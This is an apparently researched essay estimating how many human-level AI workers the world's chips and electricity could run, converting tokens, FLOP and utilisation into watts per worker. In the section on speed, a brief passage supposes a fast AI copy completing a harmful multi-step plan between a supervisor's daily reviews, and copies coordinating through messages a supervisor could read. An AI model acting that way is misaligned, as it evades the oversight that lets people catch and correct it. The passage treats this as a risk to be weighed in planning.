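# How many copies of a human-level AI could the world's power supply run

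## What is being counted, and the units it takes

The AI population is the number of AI systems, each doing the work of one skilled person, that a given stock of chips and a given supply of electricity could run at once. A finished AI model is a file that a company can load onto one machine or a million, with no extra workers to raise or school, so hardware and power set the limit. That limit matters for economic growth, which depends partly on the number of workers. It also matters for safety, because a few hundred million AI workers going wrong would be a bigger problem than a few thousand.

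The answer could be thousands or billions, depending mostly on how much power it takes to do one person's work. Ten gigawatts, or ten billion watts, is a realistic amount to consider, since AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If matching one person takes a thousand chips at about a kilowatt each, ten gigawatts runs 10,000 workers. A human brain uses about 20 watts, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026). If a machine needed only that much, ten gigawatts would run 500 million workers, and twenty gigawatts would run a billion. Nobody knows the power needed per worker precisely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that OpenAI's chips alone could run 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

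### From tokens to watts

Training makes a model by using chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts its data well. Inference is running the model afterwards. By Ostrovsky's figures, recent frontier training runs take around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and a chatbot reply around 10<sup>14</sup>, so one run takes as much computation as about a trillion replies. Large estimates of the number of copies often start from this gap, because whoever trained the model still owns the chips and can run copies on them. In *What will GPT 2030 look like*, Steinhardt (2023) calculated that the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have been enough to run it for about 3,400 years at the pace of human thought.

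A model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Producing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter (weight) the model uses. Each of those operations is one FLOP (floating-point operation), so the usual rule is 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Active parameters are the ones used for a given token, and many large models use only part of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, so it would need 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

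Chip makers advertise a peak rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In real work, a chip reaches only a fraction of that peak, called its utilisation. Utilisation is often low in inference because the arithmetic units are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30%, a range that makes the estimated number of copies vary sixfold.

A hypothetical chip with a peak of 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and 10% utilisation does 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. If it runs a model with 100 billion active parameters, which needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token, it produces 1,000 tokens a second in total across all the copies of the model it serves.

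People often confuse watts with watt-hours. A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour is the energy used in one hour at a rate of one watt. Watt-hours suit tasks that end, such as a chatbot's reply. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word prompt, less than a 10-watt bulb uses in five minutes. Agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools, use substantially more. Watts are the better unit for an AI worker that runs continuously. One that draws 1,000 watts uses 8,000 watt-hours in an eight-hour shift.

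The power figure also depends on where it is measured. A data centre uses power for cooling and for converting current, and its facility overhead (PUE, for power usage effectiveness) is the power entering the building divided by the power reaching the computers. Sharma gives a typical range of 1.2 to 1.5, which means that 67% to 83% of the power reaches the computers. Ostrovsky writes that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips themselves. The two statements are compatible, because a server also contains ordinary processors, memory, network equipment and fans. A chip's own power draw can therefore be less than half of what the site draws to run it. Sharma's calculation counts cooling twice, because the efficiency figure already allows for it and the calculation then divides by facility overhead as well. That lowers the result by only about 23%, which is small compared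 with the other uncertainties, but mistaking a chip-only figure for a whole-facility one causes an error of a factor of two or more.

### Copies, workers and full-time equivalents

A copy is one running instance of a trained model, with its own task and its own context (the text it is working from). An AI worker is the amount of running AI needed to do what one skilled person does in the same time.

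Doing one worker's job may take less than one copy or considerably more. The hypothetical chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, so it can serve ten copies at 100 tokens a second each. If every copy works at a person's pace, the chip counts as ten workers. But if the copies spend so much time trying approaches that fail, redoing work and checking one another that all ten together finish only what one person would have, the chip counts as one worker.

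"Human-level" here means that the AI does computer-based work at a skilled person's pace, to a standard an employer would accept, without somebody standing by to repair it. Physical jobs fall outside the count. Models of late 2026 clear that bar on some tasks and miss it on others:

- **Research:** the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, and in METR's next round of tests its staff found none of the evaluations that models had designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
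- **Office and freelance work:** Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, while on a set of real freelance projects the share that the best agent finished at professional quality rose from 2.5% to 16.1% with Claude Fable 5, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes another large gain since.

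A population figure is therefore a real count of workers for tasks that models can already do. For other tasks, it is the number of workers the hardware would run if the models were good enough.

Concurrent workers are AI workers running at the same moment. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, and a year has 8,760 hours, so one AI worker running all year works as many hours as about 4.4 employees (8,760 ÷ 2,000 = 4.38). Multiplying the number of concurrent workers by 4.4 therefore gives the number of full-time equivalents. This assumes there is work to do at all hours. For an AI worker that answers customers in one time zone, the multiplier is closer to one.

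Published estimates sometimes mix these units. The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) defines a digital employee by a 40-hour week, but divides the output of the world's inference chips by the tokens per second that one employee needs while working. Its 6.8 million are therefore concurrent workers, and in shifts the same chips could fill nearly 30 million full-time posts. Epoch AI divides the tokens that OpenAI's models produce in 24 hours by the tokens a person gets through in an eight-hour day, so its 7 million equal about 2.3 million concurrent workers. Measured in concurrent workers, the 01.me estimate is about three times Epoch AI's, which covers only OpenAI.

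Some people doubt that a human unit is the right one. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the "human-workday-equivalent" but says that "AI systems may not come in human-shaped units". Developers can specialise them, run them in parallel or merge them into larger systems, so tokens per completed task might be a better measure. This seems right for forecasting energy demand, but a token measure is less helpful for comparing AI workers with a workforce, an army or a team of human supervisors, which are counted in people.

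### Why speed needs its own number

One copy running at ten times human speed does as much in a day as ten copies running at human speed. If the copies otherwise match a person, both arrangements count as ten workers in the population formula.

One fast mind and many slower ones working in parallel differ in what they can do. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the drawbacks of working in parallel: the task has to split into parts, the parts have to communicate, and no part moves as fast as the one fast mind. Someone searching the internet for a fact at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. It considers one exception, that groups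 often bring varied knowledge, but adds that a fast system could try varied approaches in turn.

The risks differ too. If a supervisor reviews the work once a day, the fast copy does ten working days of reasoning on a single line of thought between reviews. Before anyone looks, it may have finished a harmful plan whose steps must be done in order. The ten slower copies each do one day's work in that time. They can act in ten places at once, and shutting one down leaves nine, but they probably have to exchange messages to carry out a joint plan, and a supervisor could read those messages.

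Operators can trade many copies for fewer, faster ones, but total output falls. Steinhardt describes a way of splitting a model's arithmetic across more chips so that k³ copies become a single copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, 125 copies become one copy at 25 times the speed, and total output falls to a fifth. Companies now sell something similar. Mowshowitz reports that customers can run Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for double the price per token. Under Steinhardt's rule, that speed-up would multiply the cost per token by about 1.6. The price may not match the cost, but the two figures are close enough to suggest that the rule is roughly usable. If the cost did double along with the price, switching every copy to the fast setting would halve the number of workers.

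So a count of copies should include their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, gives both, with about a million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed. That equals 50 million workers if each copy's thinking is worth as much as a person's, word for word. But the combined figure doesn't show that each copy could do a year of human thinking in about a week.

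### The formula

The number of concurrent workers that a supply of electricity can run is:

population = (power available × share used for inference) ÷ (power per worker × facility overhead)

The calculation below uses invented round numbers. It takes the power per worker from the less favorable case for the invented chip, in which ten copies make one worker and the chip draws 1,000 watts, including its share of the server's power.

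| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Power available to AI data centres | 10 gigawatts |
| Share used for inference | 50% |
| Power per worker, measured at the server | 1,000 watts |
| Facility overhead | 1.25 |

Half of ten gigawatts is five billion watts. Each worker takes 1,000 × 1.25 = 1,250 watts from the grid, so five billion watts can run 4 million workers at once, or about 17.5 million full-time equivalents. If the figure for power per worker already includes cooling, as 01.me's 650 watts does, the overhead factor should be 1.

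Power per worker can change the answer a thousandfold, far more than overhead or the inference share can. Overhead cannot fall below 1, so perfect cooling would add only a quarter to the invented population. Raising the inference share can at most double it. Epoch AI estimates that about 44% of OpenAI's computing goes to inference and the rest to training and experiments. A company that stopped training could shift that remaining computing to inference.

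Sharma uses the same formula in terms of computation: power × share × operations per joule ÷ the brain's operations per second. (A joule is one watt for one second.) Dividing the brain's operations per second by the hardware's operations per joule gives the power needed per worker. Sharma takes 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second for the brain and 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule for the hardware, which makes 10,000 watts. Published estimates for the brain run from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, so the range is 1,000 to 100,000 watts, even before allowing for uncertainty about the chips. Sharma calls the resulting counts ceilings on physical capacity. This is true of any count from the formula, because it assumes that every watt set aside for inference goes to useful work.

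The population is also limited by the number of chips used for inference, divided by the number of chips per worker. The true population is the smaller of the power and chip figures. In the invented case each worker occupies one chip, so 4 million workers need 4 million chips. If only 3 million were available for inference, the population would be 3 million and a quarter of the inference power would go unused. A post on 01.me estimates 15.4 million workers from power but 6.8 million from chips for early 2026. It gives little sourcing for its inputs, so the gap is only suggestive. Ostrovsky's guide also suggests that chips are the tighter limit on cost, since energy is cheap compared with hardware and a company that can buy the chips can probably pay to run them. But the guide also describes AI companies installing gas turbines while they wait for grid connections, and for those companies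 power is the tighter limit.

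## How much computation does the work of one person

The power an AI worker draws depends on how many operations a chip must perform to do one person's work. Researchers have estimated this number from the human brain, from the speed at which people read, type and think, and from the number of tokens models use on tasks that people have also done. For an eight-hour workday, the estimates range from under 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP to more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

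The task counts are the strongest evidence because they come from models doing actual work. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, they suggest roughly 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per workday. But they cover only work that models can already do, and harder work probably takes much more computation.

### Estimates from the brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate a rate of computation that would be enough to do anything a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

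The method Carlsmith trusts most estimates the brain's computation from its cells. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between them. A neuron fires on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The total also has to cover learning and slower chemical signals. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits within the same range, though he is quite unsure of this, and that the slower signals add little.

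Carlsmith also tried starting from the visual cortex, a part of the brain that software can already partly imitate. EfficientNet-B2, a program that classifies images, uses about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. His middle guesses are that classifying images is 1% of what the visual cortex does, and that doing it as well as a person would take 100 times more computation. These give 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for the visual cortex. It holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count gives 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls the guesses "very made-up" and takes the result only as weak evidence that the first range isn't much too low.

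Physical laws may set an upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> ordinary FLOP/s. This limit isn't strict, because the brain's operations need not resemble FLOP. The fourth method uses the speed at which the brain moves information, and Carlsmith didn't examine it in detail.

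Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do the work of one person, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at under 10%. He compares his estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a bridge with fewer might also stand. He also warns that he isn't a neuroscientist and that the experts he found may lean towards low numbers.

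There is a serious case that 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s or less is enough. It uses the same sum, but with a lower estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> signals crossing synapses each second. It also rests on the idea that a chip doesn't have to copy the brain neuron by neuron. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor takes far more computation than doing the arithmetic, and the same may be true of neurons. In the cortex, about 100 neurons form a closely connected group called a minicolumn. If each minicolumn does one fairly simple job, a program could do it directly in a few steps. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, does about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, so on this view one gaming PC might run a human-level mind.

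Critics reply that a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only on dense blocks of numbers, while the brain's wiring is sparse, with most neurons unconnected to most others. A card that treated the wiring as a dense block would spend most of its time multiplying by zero, and the job would take around 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The critics also estimate that the job would require fetching about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes from memory each second. An RTX 4090 can fetch about 10<sup>12</sup>, so the job would take about 100 cards.

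Another objection is that the low estimate may allow too little computation for learning. The chemistry inside each synapse keeps changing, and tracking it might take 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, compared with about one in the low estimate. That also leads to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, though a brain that never learned would need much less.

Both objections assume that the program imitates the brain's wiring fairly closely, but the low estimate is based on the opposite assumption. Settling the matter would require a much better understanding of what groups of neurons compute. Until then, 10<sup>15</sup> seems a reasonable middle figure, though it could be a hundred times too high or too low.

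The computation a language model needs to do a person's work depends on the model's size and on how many tokens it processes on the job. Even a perfect brain estimate wouldn't give us that figure, because it would describe a program about as efficient as the brain, which nobody has written. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a model with 100 billion active parameters would produce 5,000 tokens a second, about 600 times as fast as people think in words. A model able to do the job may need far less computation than that, and running a less able model at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s may not help.

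The count depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI notes that at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per worker, OpenAI's chips would run only about 100,000 workers, while its token-based estimate is 7 million. It describes the gap as about 500-fold, but the two published figures differ by a factor of 70, and by only about 20 when both count workers running at the same moment.

### Estimates from the speed of language

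A simpler approach is to ask how fast a model has to run to keep up with a person's words. People type about 52 words a minute on average (1.2 tokens a second) and read about 238 (5.3 tokens a second). Epoch AI uses the speed of thought, around 380 words a minute, which is 8.4 tokens a second or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Tom Davidson, who researches how quickly AI might advance, allows 10 words (about 13 tokens) a second as a deliberate overestimate of everything a person writes, says and thinks.

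These rates vary by less than a factor of twelve, much less than the brain estimates do. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP for a day of typing and 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> for a day at Davidson's rate. At 1,000 tokens a second, the hypothetical chip from the previous section could keep up with about 120 people thinking.

But probably no one knows the speed of thought this precisely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute, a fifth of Epoch AI's rate for what should be the same thing. Some thinking also isn't in words. A mechanic who hears that an engine sounds wrong may reach for the right tool without putting anything into words.

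The method also treats one of the model's tokens as worth one token of human thought. This underestimates the model's efficiency on some tasks, such as translation, where Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person would use in thinking. It overestimates the model's efficiency when the model writes pages of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a skilled person would reach immediately. Language rates are probably good enough for a job that consists mostly of reading and answering messages. For most other jobs, somebody has to give the work to a model and count the tokens.

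### Counting tokens on real tasks

METR times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. On tasks that take a person about an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. Eight such tasks would fill a workday and use 800,000 to 8 million tokens, 3 to 33 times the figure for human thought. That workday would take between 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, depending on where GPT-5's size falls in Epoch AI's range. The tokens for each hour of work would cost $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 an hour.

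*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) gives newer figures from office work. Staff at SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, use agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to turn spreadsheets into dashboards, draw charts, build financial models and analyse company earnings. Based on the costs of these tasks, eight hours of analyst work seems to take very roughly $7 to $30 worth of tokens. At the firm's estimated average price of $0.99 per million tokens, that is about 7 to 30 million tokens per workday.

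The office agents seem to use several times as many tokens as GPT-5 did, but most of those tokens are the same text processed repeatedly. An agent works in steps, such as opening a file or running a calculation, and at each step the model receives the whole history so far. To avoid repeating the work, the provider stores the model's earlier calculations on that history in a cache. In SemiAnalysis's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model takes in about 300 tokens for every one it writes, and more than 90% of the input comes from the cache.

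Suppose that a workday takes 15 million tokens in those proportions. About 50,000 of them are output, 1.5 million are fresh input, and 13.5 million are cached input. Adding them up as equals is misleading, because they take very different amounts of work:

- **Output tokens** cost $25 per million at list price. The model writes them one after another, which keeps the chip's utilisation low.
- **Fresh input tokens** cost $5 per million. Each needs about as much arithmetic as an output token, but the chip can process thousands at once, so it wastes less time.
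- **Cached input tokens** cost $0.50 per million. They need almost no new arithmetic, although they take up memory and the model still has to refer back to them whenever it writes something new.

These proportions fit the reported price of $0.99 per million tokens. With exactly 90% of the input cached, the average is $1.03.

Excluding cached tokens, the day comes to 1.55 million tokens, or about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters. Counting all 15 million tokens equally would give 3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, ten times too high. By this estimate, the office agent does no more arithmetic than GPT-5 would at the same size, despite the much larger token count. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the usual rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter per token omits the computation for attention over a long context. It would also be higher if Opus 4.7 has more than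 100 billion active parameters, which seems likely. Anthropic doesn't publish the size, but one outside guess is 400 billion, which would raise the day's computation to about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

A token count should be given with the size of the model that produced it. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's Mythos model costs five times as much per token as Opus but can solve the same problem with fewer tokens, which offsets much of the difference. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.7, including Claude Fable 5.2, and they could use more or fewer tokens per workday.

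Token size also varies between models. Jellyfish Research's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* describes how Opus 4.7 splits text into smaller pieces than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic says the same text can produce 35% more tokens, and some users have measured increases of up to 46%. This error is minor compared with the others here, but it's easy to miss when comparing two models.

### How far to trust the task counts

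The tokens a model uses on one attempt at a task can understate the tokens needed to finish it, because the attempt may fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for the chance that a model succeeds on tasks of different lengths. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR put it at 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the model would fail about half of all tasks near three hours long, more than most employers would accept from a person.

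Retries can fix some failures. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and failures are obvious, the model needs two attempts on average, so the tokens per finished job double. At a 20% chance, it needs five. But a 50% success rate could mean that the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, in which case retrying doesn't help. The truth is probably in between, so assuming that the tokens only double is optimistic.

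An agent's failures are often not obvious, so somebody has to check its work. If a person spends two hours checking work that would have taken a person eight, the agent has saved at most six hours. Another model could do the checking, but the count should then include its tokens too.

Multiplying an hour's tokens by eight also assumes that a long task is several short ones. An eight-hour task has more to keep track of and more chances for an early mistake to go unnoticed until late. If every step adds the same amount of text to the history and the model rereads all of it each time, a task with eight times as many steps involves 64 times as much reading. Caching removes most of the arithmetic, and an agent can replace its old history with a summary, so the real increase should be much smaller, but it could still be more than eightfold. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seems to need a budget in the tens of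 millions of tokens to reach a time horizon of only a few hours, although it probably used less than the full budget.

The office figures have a different weakness because SemiAnalysis chose the tasks. People naturally give agents the jobs that agents do well, such as building a chart from a clean spreadsheet, where mistakes are fairly easy to spot. Managing a team or choosing a research direction would probably take many more tokens per workday.

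It is also hard to tell how much of the spending replaces human work. Nishball and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee each month, with a few people using far more than the rest. That is nearly 240 million tokens per employee each working day, assuming 21 working days a month, or 8 to 34 times the amount estimated to be needed for a day's analyst work. The firm says agents let it do things it couldn't do before, but it seems unlikely that every employee has gained the output of 8 to 34 colleagues. A good share of the tokens probably goes on extras, false starts and work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

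Some token use produces no useful work. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days while an internal dashboard ranked the heaviest users, and that some had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. Dividing a company's total token use by the tokens in a workday can therefore overstate how many AI workers it is running.

As Epoch AI points out about its own estimate, some work can't be done with any number of tokens. For the freelance projects that the best agent failed, a token count would only measure how long the agent kept trying.

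### Harder work may take far more

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, ranks all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest to automate. It assumes that the computation needed to replace one worker rises exponentially along this ranking, from 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per year for the easiest tasks to 10<sup>24</sup>, a billion times more, for the hardest. If *i* is a task's position, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, the yearly requirement per worker is 10<sup>15 + 9*i*</sup> FLOP.

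The low end comes from reading printed characters, one of the first tasks that computers automated. An early neural network needed up to about a million FLOP per character, so reading 20 characters a second for a full year comes to a little under 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. The high end comes from Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP over a full year, which Epoch AI raised to 10<sup>24</sup> because the brain is very efficient. Because the high end is based on a brain estimate, it can't serve as independent support for one. Epoch AI allows for errors of a hundredfold in either direction.

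Those figures apply when the AI is strong enough for the task. *GATE* also lets a weaker AI make up for its limits by using more computation. With the default settings, a task that calls for ten times more training computation than the largest model received takes 100 times more computation to run. The multiplier is capped at 100,000, which corresponds to a task that calls for about 300 times more training computation. Beyond that point, AI cannot do the task until someone trains a larger model or finds a better method.

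An AI doing office work for three eight-hour shifts a day, at 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per shift, would use about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP a year. That is roughly six-tenths of the way up the scale from the easiest tasks to the hardest. The hardest tasks would then take about 3,000 times as much computation per worker, so chips that could run a million analysts could run only around 300 workers on them. This ratio is little more than a guess, since nobody has measured the top of the scale. But computation per worker seems to rise with difficulty, so an estimate based on office tasks probably overstates how many scientists or executives the same chips could run.

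The table converts each estimate to an eight-hour workday (28,800 seconds). The token methods calculate computation by multiplying the number of tokens by twice the number of active parameters. The figures exclude retries and checking.

| Method | Amount used | Active parameters assumed | FLOP per workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, low estimate | 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s | None | 2.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
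| Brain, middle estimate | 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | None | 2.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Brain, range from counting signals | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | None | 2.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Typing speed | 33,000 tokens | 100 billion | 6.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Reading speed | 152,000 tokens | 100 billion | 3.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 100 billion | 4.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
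| Ten words a second | 384,000 tokens | 100 billion | 7.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| GPT-5 on software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 100 billion | 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, guessed size | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 50 to 300 billion | 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Opus 4.7 on office tasks | 0.7 to 3.1 million uncached tokens | 100 billion | 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 6.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
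| Opus 4.7 on office tasks, guessed size | 0.7 to 3.1 million uncached tokens | 400 billion | 5.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 2.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Hardest tasks in the economy, assumed | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per year | None | 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

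## How much electricity one AI worker uses

An AI worker doing office tasks probably draws between 100 watts and 2.5 kilowatts while it works, including its share of the data centre's cooling. The low figure comes from meters on servers doing professional tasks, and the high one is estimated from token prices. The metered evidence is better, but it covers only openly available models and work those models can already do.

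### From arithmetic to watts

Nvidia's GB300, a recent AI chip, draws 1,400 watts and has a peak rate of 14 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 4-bit numbers, the lowest precision it supports. Each operation therefore takes at least 10<sup>-13</sup> joules. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token, so a token takes 0.02 joules at the peak rate. At 30% utilisation it takes about 0.07 joules, and at 5% it takes 0.4.

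GPT-5 used roughly 0.8 million to 8 million tokens for a workday of software tasks. Over eight hours, the chip averages from about 2 watts, with the fewest tokens and the best utilisation, to about 110 watts, with the most tokens and the worst utilisation.

The rest of the data centre adds to the chip's own power use. A rack of 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1,950 watts per chip. Cooling and power conversion bring the total to about 2,500 watts per chip, 1.8 times what the chip itself draws. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, uses nearly the same ratio (1.72), based on Google's production servers, where the AI chips use 58% of the energy for a typical chatbot reply. Counting the whole facility, one AI worker therefore uses about 3 to 200 watts.

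### Why writing takes more energy than reading

Utilisation depends heavily on whether the model is reading or writing. To write a token, the chip has to fetch every active parameter from its memory. At 4 bits each, 100 billion parameters fill 50 billion bytes. If the memory delivers 8 trillion bytes a second, fetching the parameters takes about 6 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.014 milliseconds. A chip serving a single user would spend over 99% of its time waiting for memory, and each token would use up to 9 joules.

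Operators avoid most of this waste by batching, which means generating the next token for many users at once. The chip fetches the parameters once and applies them to every user's text. With 100 users, utilisation rises to about 23% and the energy per token falls to about 0.09 joules.

When the model reads input, each fetch of its weights from memory serves thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits the chip. As a rule of thumb, chip utilisation is about 60% when the model reads and 5% to 15% when it writes.

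An agent with a server to itself uses a lot of power. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) describes a test in which a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, did 50 software tasks one at a time on a server with two Nvidia Blackwell chips. The server averaged 1,406 watts. The AI chips used 56% of that, the ordinary processors 24%, the memory 1% and other parts the rest.

Companies with many customers can fill their batches with queries, so laboratory tests often overstate their electricity use per query. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2026), in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimate a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for frontier models in large-scale use. They find that well-known estimates based on less realistic conditions were 4 to 20 times too high. But they expect agents to use over ten times as much energy per query as ordinary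 chat, partly because the chips can serve fewer agents at once.

Batching saves less energy when contexts are long, because the chip can share the model's parameters among users but has to process each user's text separately. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a model of only 1 billion parameters on an Nvidia H200. When the model wrote ten tokens per request, running 16 requests together cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.3 for contexts of 512 tokens. For contexts of about 4,000 tokens, it cut the energy by a factor of only 1.17, probably because most of the energy then went on reading each request's own prompt.

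The energy per written token also depends on how much the model writes. In the same tests, with the longer context and 16 requests at a time, it fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72 when each request wrote 512 tokens instead of ten, because the energy used to read the prompt was spread over more output. Even 0.72 joules is more than the arithmetic estimate for a model a hundred times larger.

Parameter count is a poor guide to the energy that small models use. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that within one family of models, energy per token rose only 7.3-fold from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It also found that Mixtral 8×7B, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, took about as much energy as an ordinary model with 8 billion. Better serving software saved another 25% to 40%.

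Published figures for larger models are mostly above the arithmetic estimate. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gives a range of about 0.4 to 7 joules per written token and uses 1.8 as a middle value. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 0.37 joules for a model with 120 billion parameters. Multiplying these figures by an agent's total token count would greatly overestimate its energy use, because agents write very few of the tokens they process.

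### The cost of rereading

Caching lets an agent skip most of the arithmetic of rereading its history, but the chip still has to fetch the stored results from memory for each token it generates. If fetching them takes much energy, an estimate based on arithmetic alone will be too low.

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) examined ten weeks of logs from one engineer who used Claude Code. The logs covered nearly a billion tokens, about 95% of them cached, and the model read about 260 tokens from the cache for every token it wrote. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GitHub's coding agent, whose median request has 68,000 tokens of context, about 63,000 of them from the cache.

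In a typical request from the engineer's logs, the model reread 153,355 cached tokens, read 804 new ones and wrote 389. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that the request used 0.66 watt-hours if rereading takes no energy, and 30.1 if it takes as much as reading for the first time. Their preferred method, which counts the energy needed to fetch the stored calculations but not to redo them, gives 11.5. For the engineer's whole workload, that method gives about 4.9 kilowatt-hours per working day, while EcoLogits, a calculator that ignores everything the model reads, gives 0.19.

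Nobody has checked either method against measured electricity use for contexts this long. The larger estimate depends on a formula that the researchers tested on requests with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output, and they say their figures are at or near the high end of what is plausible. Using the lower H100 figure for the energy needed to move data, the total could be about a third as large. Even so, rereading seems to use too much energy to ignore.

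Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, made a rougher estimate by taking Epoch AI's figure for the energy used by a chatbot query with a very long prompt and dividing it among the types of token in proportion to their prices. This gives about 7 joules for an output token, 1.4 for a fresh input token and 0.14 for a cached one. He calls it "napkin math", and prices may not reflect energy use well.

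At those rates, a workday of office tasks with 50,000 output tokens, 1.5 million fresh input tokens and 13.5 million cached ones uses about 1.2 kilowatt-hours, an average of 150 watts over eight hours. Cached tokens account for more than 40% of that energy. This calculation uses Couch's figure of 10% for the energy of a cached token relative to a fresh one. With figures from 1% to 25%, the average would range from about 90 to 250 watts.

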